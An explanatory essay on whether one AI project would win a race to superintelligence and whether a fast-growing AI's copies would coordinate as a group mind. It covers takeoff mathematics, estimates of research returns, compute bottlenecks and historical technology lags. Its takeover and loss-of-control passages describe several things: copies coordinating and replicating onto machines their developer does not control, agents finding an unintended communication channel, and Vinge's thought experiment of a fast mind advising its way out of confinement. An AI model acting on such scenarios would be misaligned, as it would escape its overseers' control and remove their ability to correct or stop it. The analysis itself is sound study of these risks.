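# Would one AI project win a race to superintelligence, and would a fast-growing AI become a group mind of its own copies?

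## What are the two claims, and where do they come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that each improvement speeds up the next. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Two predictions often accompany the idea of an intelligence explosion. The first is that the AI project in front when the explosion starts will pull so far ahead that it comes to dominate everyone else. The second is that the AI will copy itself, the copies will act as a coordinated group or even as a single mind, and people will soon be unable to stop them.

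We will call these the "race claim" and the "copies claim." They rest on different facts, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. They are easy to confuse because both begin with fast growth and end with somebody or something in charge of the world.

### Weights, copies and agents

Both claims depend on the fact that a finished AI model is a file that many computers can run at once. This is now routine, though early writers had to imagine it.

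The file holds the model's weights, a list of hundreds of billions of numbers or more in the largest systems. During training, a developer's computers feed the model huge amounts of text and other material and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Running the model is a separate operation that takes much less computing. A computer loads the weights, takes in text such as a question, and calculates a continuation. This normally leaves the weights unchanged, so information from one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless someone stores it and passes it on.

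A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies of one model share the same weights, and therefore the same skills and habits, but each has its own instructions and record of what has happened so far. Even copies with identical instructions can diverge, because a model's output usually depends partly on chance. An agent is a model running with tools and a task. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a command line or web browser, and feeds the result back to the model. Repeating this cycle lets the model take many steps without a person directing each one.

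Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, and that eight chips can hold the weights and work on forty tasks at a time. When training ends, the same chips form 12,500 sets of eight and can run half a million copies. For the race claim, this means that a company whose model becomes good enough to do AI research gains a whole research staff at once. For the copies claim, it means that the members of the supposed group already exist, because the developer started them in the ordinary course of business. Self-replication is narrower and means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without an instruction from its operator.

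### Origins, 1965 to 2014

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. In the best-known line, he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers tend to leave out this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends the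 quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). Good's passage is about one machine and humanity as a whole, and doesn't mention rival laboratories or copies of the machine.

Both claims appear in early form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a symposium paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought governments could not prevent it even if they all feared it, because each advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He was describing a race, though he did not go on to discuss who would win it.

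Vinge went further on copies. He distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and he expected the better kind to be a "Society of Mind", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, with some very competent components. Its parts would communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows. It could copy and merge pieces of its own ego, and its self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He mostly asserted these features rather than arguing for them, and he did not ask whether the pieces would want the same things. Hal Finney recalled, in a mailing-list message that Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) answered, that the people of Earth in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* also seem to have been merging into one super-intelligence, through something like telepathy and without advanced AI.

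The end state in the race claim, a singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow and enforce might too. A decisive lead in AI is therefore one of several ways a singleton could form. Bostrom judged it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one, but he based this partly on the long historical growth of social organisation from bands to states to international bodies. His estimate is therefore weak support for the race claim, which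 requires the singleton to come from one project's lead.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over the race claim in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In the debate, "foom" means an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind". His wording leaves open how many minds are involved because the dispute was about whether a small party could outgrow the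 world.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for that debate, made a separate argument for the copies claim in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He considered software that closely emulates human brains. Such emulations would be easy to copy, and the copies would then diverge and interact with one another. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups whose members put the group's goals before their own survival. His argument concerns selection among emulated people, so it does not automatically apply to language models, which a company trains, copies and deletes as it sees fit.

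Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses ideas behind both claims. It describes a crossover, the point after which an AI does much of the work of improving itself, and concludes that a fast or medium-length takeoff is likely and a slow one possible. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's page on the takeoff chapter, calls the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial in the book, and its writer does not think the argument holds. The book also popularized the term decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. This advantage is a capacity, so a project could in principle have it and decline to use it to create the world order called a singleton. For the copies claim, the book provides the idea of a collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects that together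 vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. This definition does not require the smaller intellects to be copies of one another or to form one mind.

### Four steps in each claim

Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments as numbered premises, because a critic can then see exactly what must be false for the conclusion to fail. His own version runs from human-level AI to AI above the best human, and from there to AI as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse. He adds "absent defeaters" throughout, to allow for wars, bans or plain disinclination. The conclusion is only that superintelligence will exist, which settles neither who would own it nor how many there would be. The race claim needs premises of its own:

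1. Growth feeds on itself: AI does enough of the work of AI research that each improvement brings the next one sooner.
2. The leader's margin over the nearest follower widens as this goes on.
3. Rivals cannot close the margin by copying what the leader has done.
4. The margin turns into control over everyone else.

Self-feeding growth does not necessarily widen the leader's margin. If a follower travels the same curve six months later, it stays six months behind however steep the curve becomes, although the gap in capability may become very large. Whether the gap in time or the gap in capability matters depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the leader can do with six months. A leader's methods and models also spread to rivals through publication, hiring, imitation and theft, which is known as diffusion. The claim requires diffusion to be slower than the leader's own progress, and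 whether it is slower is an empirical question.

Published versions often combine several of these steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert statements and describes a three-stage "dominance doctrine" in which automated research produces an insurmountable lead in AI, the lead yields a decisive strategic advantage, and the holder uses that advantage to neutralise opponents. The first stage includes self-feeding growth, a widening margin and rivals' failure to catch up. A reader can accept that AI can speed up AI research without accepting the rest of that stage, though combining the steps may make the rest seem to follow.

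Whether a project's lead would give it control also depends on how fast AI capability grows. Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, is the reading group's page on decisive strategic advantage. In its comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If he is right, a slow takeoff would weaken both the first and last steps of the race claim.

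The copies claim divides in a similar way:

1. The AI replicates.
2. The copies share aims.
3. They coordinate.
4. People cannot stop them.

The replication step, in its weak sense, already happens in ordinary use, since developers run large numbers of copies every day. Replication makes a system harder for its developer to switch off only when the system copies itself onto machines the developer does not control.

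Copies of a model can have the same weights without having the same goals. Two copies told to get the best price for different clients have opposed goals during the negotiation. The group-mind claim requires a deeper aim that both would put ahead of their instructions. *Paths to singleton*, an attempt to map how an AI takeoff might end, lists among its background assumptions that agents with the same utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) will coordinate well enough to count as a single agent. The essay says that it neither explains nor justifies these assumptions. This one is a reasonable simplification for a map, but it grants most of what the group-mind claim needs to prove. It takes for granted that agents with a common utility function will coordinate, and nobody has shown that copies of a language model have one.

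To coordinate, copies need a communication channel, a way to recognise and trust one another, and a division of labour. Agents can find a channel that nobody meant them to have, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But even a well-coordinated group may run on computers whose owner can cut the power. The last step in the argument is therefore loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or shut down an AI system when they choose to. Vinge supported this step with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do and want your advice. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely find advice that happened to set you free. His argument depends on the prisoner's speed and cleverness, and would apply to one prisoner as much as to a group.

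Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it. The probability of all four holding would then be about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so someone can find every step plausible and still think the whole claim is probably false. Serious harm is still possible if only a later step fails, because a group of copies could do damage for a month, for example, before people manage to stop it.

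### Either claim could be true alone

Three companies might reach the same level of AI within weeks of one another, and each company's copies might merge into a tightly integrated group. The copies claim may then be true for all three groups while the race claim is false, because no group can dominate the other two. *Paths to singleton* calls such a lasting arrangement a stable multipolar outcome, in which several agents each control some of the world's resources.

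If one company pulls far ahead and its system does exactly as its operators say, the race claim is true and the copies claim is false. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect this outcome. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine assumes operators will be able to keep a superintelligence under control. Believers in what they call the "extinction doctrine" largely share its forecast of the pace of progress but deny that assumption. A third group of experts, who hold the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over a large share of human work without giving anyone overwhelming power or escaping control, so both claims would fail.

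Dominance does not require a unified mind either. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and might contain many independent minds. His later note says it could be as varied internally as a liberal democratic state. One project could rule the world through millions of copies that disagree among themselves, provided something at the top settled the important disagreements.

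The two claims are logically independent, but each could still affect how likely the other is. A leading project that fears a close rival has less time to check whether its AI's copies are obedient. Copying can also undo a victory. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned, as one of the factors other people stress, that successful competitors might divide and differentiate, which would leave a family of related agents instead of one winner. If the copies broke free as a coordinated group, the company that built them would drop out of the race just as it seemed to have won, and the group would become the leading project.

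## Does exponential growth widen a leader's advantage?

If two projects improve along the same exponential curve, with one a few months behind, the leader's system stays the same number of times better than the follower's for as long as the curve lasts. The leader's proportional advantage grows only if growth is faster than exponential, or if the leader grows at a higher rate than its rivals. The claim that one project would win the race therefore needs one of these conditions as well as rapid progress.

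### Two projects on the same curve

Let x be a project's capability, measured on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning, such as how much research its AI can do on a fixed set of chips. The follower reaches every capability level a fixed number of months after the leader. Call this lead time L.

If capability x doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the ratio of leader to follower is 2^(L/D). For example, if the doubling time and the lag are both four months, the follower is at 50 when the leader is at 100. A year later, after three more doublings, they are at 400 and 800. The absolute gap has grown from 50 to 400, but the ratio is still 2 and the follower is still four months behind. The absolute gap matters if some fixed amount of extra capability would let the leader do something decisive. The ratio usually matters more when the two compete directly, as in a price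 war or an arms race.

If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio between leader and follower falls. With linear growth of one unit a month and the same four-month lag, the follower is at 4 when the leader is at 8, and at 36 when the leader is at 40, so the ratio drops from 2 to 1.11. If x grows as the square of time, the absolute gap keeps widening, but the ratio still falls towards 1.

Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, widens the leader's advantage as a ratio. The textbook example is hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = x², where the growth rate is proportional to x. Its solution is x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at a finite date T. A follower L months behind has x = 1/(T + L − t), so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t). The table compares the three shapes of growth for a three-month lag.

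| Months before the leader's T | Straight line, begun 24 months before T | Exponential, doubling every 3 months | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 2 | 4 |

A leader's relative advantage depends on how many doublings fit within its lead time. On the hyperbolic curve, a three-month lead amounts to about a third of a doubling when the leader is a year from T, and two doublings when it is a month from T. The relative gap therefore grows sharply even though the follower is still only three months behind.

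However, no real quantity becomes infinite. The leader eventually reaches a physical or practical limit, and the follower reaches the same limit three months later, which brings the ratio back to 1. Hyperbolic growth therefore gives the leader a large but temporary relative advantage, which it can keep only if it uses that time to stop the follower from reaching the limit too.

The leader can also gain by growing at a higher rate than its rivals. Suppose two projects start level, and one doubles every four months while the other doubles every five. The ratio between them is 2 after 20 months, 4 after 40 months and 8 after 60 months. In general it grows as e^((g1 − g2)t), where g1 and g2 are the two growth rates. The lead time also lengthens, from five months at month 20 to fifteen months at month 60. Hanson's UberTool, a company with private tools, had this kind of advantage. The effect requires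 only ordinary exponential growth, but it lasts only while rivals can't use the leader's methods.

The scale on a chart can hide these differences. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each ECI point as a fixed multiple of capability. Its estimates imply that doubling effective computing (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) adds about 4.5 points. For comparison, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. A leader that always had twice its rival's effective computing would stay about 4.5 points ahead, so the two lines would run parallel on an ECI chart, even though the gap would widen on a linear chart of effective computing as both projects grew.

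### When research speeds itself up

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to work out what would determine the shape of an AI's growth curve. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster chips, which let it do more thinking, which it can then reinvest. Growth accelerates if the returns stay roughly steady from round to round, and dies away if they shrink quickly.

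Yudkowsky looked for evidence in areas including chess programs, Moore's law and human evolution. Hominid brains grew roughly fourfold over a few million years, and he argued that this would not have happened if larger brains had brought steeply diminishing returns. This argument concerns the survival value of brains, and it is hard to infer from it the returns on redesigning a training algorithm. He did not claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve of return on investment, so that people could check the curves against history and rule some out.

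Economists already had a suitable equation. Cunningham and colleagues adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. On one simple measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. L now stands for research labour rather than lead time. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling the staff less than doubles the output. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become once people have found the easy ones.

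Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is positive and the human staff is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. This fits the historical record, in which steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research work, so L rises in proportion to A. Up to a constant, the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). It rises with A when λ is greater than β, which is to say when

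r = λ/β > 1.

This ratio, r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and the leader's ratio falls towards 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the leader's ratio stays constant. If r is above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date and the leader's ratio grows without limit. The equation dx/dt = x² describes the extreme case in which improvements never get harder to find and extra researchers never duplicate work.

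Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through examples in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as much work as the one before, but twice as much AI labour is available, so it takes only 63 per cent as long. The next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. In theory, the infinite series fits into less than three months. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes the work an improvement requires from the calendar time it takes. Improvements can require more and more work and still arrive faster, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion.

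If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, though the first year would still contain five or six doublings without any new chips, which they roughly compare to the yearly pace of the best AI systems today. Progress could still feel very fast to people living through it, but the slowdown would slowly shrink the leader's ratio.

### Estimates of r

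Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, so researchers estimate it from past human research, comparing how fast efficiency rose with how fast the research workforce grew. Eth and Davidson, in a report from the research group Forethought, rely most on an Epoch analysis of image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. A much cruder comparison of progress in algorithms generally with the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates gives about 4.

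Eth and Davidson then make two large adjustments to the estimate. They first raise it because these figures leave out both improvements made after training, such as better tools around a model, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Each could raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, giving a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had ever more chips to experiment on. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of this final range.

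The adjustments are judgements, and the underlying data also have problems. A count of researchers is a poor measure of their quality, and the image-recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the argument about more AI labour depends on the computing power needed to run one. On these numbers, r could plausibly be above or below 1. Even if it starts above 1, it must eventually drop to zero as software nears the limit of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit is just above human level.

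In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from software and chips together. At three times that rate, a six-month lead equals eighteen months of ordinary progress, and at ten times it equals five years. A modest explosion would therefore make a lead considerably more valuable, but only the larger, less likely one would make a half-year lead resemble the difference between technological generations.

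### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers usually have to test a new training method to learn whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. A million AIs doing research on the same chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results.

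Economists express the objection with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function, which combines labour L and computing K like this:

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can stand in for the other. At 1, labour and chips are interchangeable. At 0, more labour always helps, but doubling it less than doubles output. Below 0, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. If K is fixed and L becomes infinite, output can rise only by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, uses the example of ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30 times even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The same formula gives a limit below 6 at ρ = −0.4 and 2 at ρ = −1. A small change in ρ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore determine whether there is room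 for an explosion.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power at AI companies, using shifts in the companies' mix of the two as relative prices changed. Labour looked like a good substitute when they counted raw computing power, but a strong complement when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive.

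A simpler calculation suggests that a software intelligence explosion would not happen. A machine-generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives computing about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. If the supply of chips stays fixed, AI can increase only the labour input, so the effective r falls by a factor of about three, to below 1. The piece itself argues for experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, because the existing data cannot support much confidence either way.

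One reply is that the formula is symmetrical, so a strongly negative ρ also implies that unlimited chips would hardly help a fixed research staff. Yet computing for AI experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, far more than the workforce, and companies still find both worth paying for. Defenders of the objection can answer that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the frontier. This number has changed much less, because the largest models grew along with the chip supply.

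Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. AI researchers might catch bugs before a run starts, stop bad runs early and learn more from each result. Eth and Davidson add that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

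Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, weakens this reply by reporting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to discover and check. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously related evidence that past algorithmic gains worked mainly for large models. In the extreme case they consider, capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computing. Better algorithms then help only until efficiency matches training computing, after which nothing improves until more chips arrive. Another explanation they offer for the evidence is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If they had stopped getting more chips, they might have found different methods.

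Time is a separate limit, because each new generation has to wait for a long training run, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others however many researchers are available. Phil Trammell makes this point in a July 2026 report for Epoch, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make a run three times shorter and still give the model ten times more effective compute. This works as long as efficiency keeps improving between runs.

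Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop that runs through software alone from wider loops that also include chip design and production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a "full-stack" explosion to spread it over many countries and industries. If chips are the bottleneck, a better algorithm gives its owner less of an advantage, and growth depends more on who can buy or build hardware. That could still favour the leader because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a more capable model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and better models. But AI companies still get most of their money from investors, who can also fund a follower.

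### An explosion in what?

A leader's advantage can grow in one ability without growing in every other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. AI might become extremely good at problems with quick, checkable answers, such as making code run faster, while progressing much more slowly on messier work. A leader could then be a hundred times ahead in optimising software but only slightly ahead in running a factory.

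The same unevenness can cut acceleration short. Suppose training a model involves two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls once the other stage makes up most of the cost. The leader's ratio over the follower would grow during the spurt and shrink again when the follower reached the same limit. While the spurt lasted, an observer would have trouble telling it from the start of an explosion.

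### Is the loop running in 2026?

AI systems do a large amount of work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum in fifteen months. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from the same document. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

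OpenAI's spending has moved the same way. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise starting in late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

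These figures mostly measure inputs and intermediate products. Writing eight times as many lines of code does not mean making eight times as much progress, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents and get little back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company recognised this as an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If writing code is half of a job and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets less than twice as fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that growing AI participation in research is not in itself evidence of a sustained loop, because each round of improvements has to increase the capacity for the next.

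METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has tested a small piece of the loop. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Over 82 steps, contributors had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further one per cent of speed, and stressed how uncertain this figure was. METR then set six AI models to work on a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A robot that can reach only the low branches of an apple tree will strip them quickly and then be of little use, however many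 apples remain. Progress of that sort produces large early gains but no explosion, unless later AI systems can make the improvements that earlier ones could not.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most complete attempt to combine such evidence in a calibration dated September 2026. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even without growth in staff or chips. They set the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third quantity at 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent.

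Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

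This comparison probably overstates how much the AI helps. People tend to overestimate their own gains, and the authors say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in an engineer's work means a smaller gain in research as a whole. However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year in which new models were becoming more useful, so the latest models may be worth more per point.

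The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain, and changing one input can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year that covers all stages of development. If the tenfold estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the observed 9 per cent. The threshold goes back up if research effort has also grown faster than threefold, which it may have, given OpenAI's hundredfold jump in coding inference.

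In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming. Still, the central estimate is that AI's own contribution cannot keep progress accelerating. Recent progress has also depended on staff and chip supplies that multiply every year. Under those conditions, a lead of a given number of months keeps a project ahead by a roughly constant ratio. To pull further ahead, it has to hire, build or invent more than its rivals. Ordinary business records would sharpen the central estimate by showing how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how research budgets divide between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI, but the companies have published only fragments of these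 figures.

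## Can rivals keep up with the leading project?

Rivals have kept up so far at the public frontier. On Epoch's capabilities index, no model released since early 2024 has held the top score for much longer than three months. But even a lead of a few weeks could be decisive in a fast takeoff, so the usual gap between projects matters only relative to how long the takeoff lasts.

### Lead time and takeoff length

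Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the usual gap between projects with the length of a takeoff. If projects are usually months apart and a takeoff takes days or weeks, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second starts its own. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A takeoff lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

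To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. He gives these approximate lags:

| Technology | First to have it | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
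| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

He concludes that rival projects developing strategically important technologies are typically a few months to a few years apart. Two projects are therefore very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but several are very likely to go through a slow one together.

Six cases involving the same two governments are weak evidence. Three of the lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so an average would describe none of them. Some of these technologies may also be poor models for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas a country without the best stealth bomber has a slightly worse plane. The essay compares AI to the bomber, and says a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI.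 It makes an exception for a takeoff in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself without limit.

The leader may win even when two takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. Each AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months from the crossover. This is the superexponential case again, in which a fixed lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability.

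Bostrom expects imitation to help rivals catch up with the leader, but less so if they are far behind. He compares a follower to a cyclist who is sheltered by the rider in front but loses that shelter after dropping too far back. A project that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest methods because they depend on earlier ones it never mastered.

### UberTool and the AI in a basement

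Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether a project can make this kind of progress without the rest of the world. Hanson thought investors would be right to dismiss a company like UberTool, which relies on its own private tools. He argued that a real company buys most of what it needs from others, so improving its own tools speeds up only part of its work, and that it usually gains more by selling a good tool than by keeping it private. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. The team's ideas spread through the computer industry, but the laboratory did not outgrow other organizations.

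Hanson also doubted that a few brilliant ideas could let a small project overtake the world. He thought that a system's capability comes mostly from accumulated content, meaning many facts, skills and small improvements contributed by many people. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he considered even that far too little.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was incomplete because better computer tools helped his engineers without improving their brains. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would improve the ability it used to make further improvements. He also argued that fairly small differences in design between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous effects, so a few insights could matter more than Hanson allowed. In his view, a self-improving AI would need some computers and published human knowledge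 to start, and could do most of the remaining work internally.

The two also disagreed about trade between AIs. Yudkowsky observed that AI developers could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in, because each system stored knowledge in its own way. Hanson expected standards to emerge, as they do in most industries, and thought that systems able to share would outgrow isolated ones.

Later events partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and they run on chips that very few companies can make, which looks much more like Hanson's economy than like an AI in a basement. Models of different designs can also learn from one another through ordinary text. But one general method has produced systems that write code, translate and prove theorems, which fits badly with Hanson's picture of many separately built skills. The evidence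 does not yet cover the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, where the AI does nearly all of its own research.

Christiano later gave a rough estimate for Hanson's side of the argument. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group, he wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comments that with a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a larger project would need a smaller gain, so one that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain.

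### A lead built from secrets

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead without any sudden jump. He granted Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but still put the chance that a single project would become able to dominate the world at 30 per cent or more.

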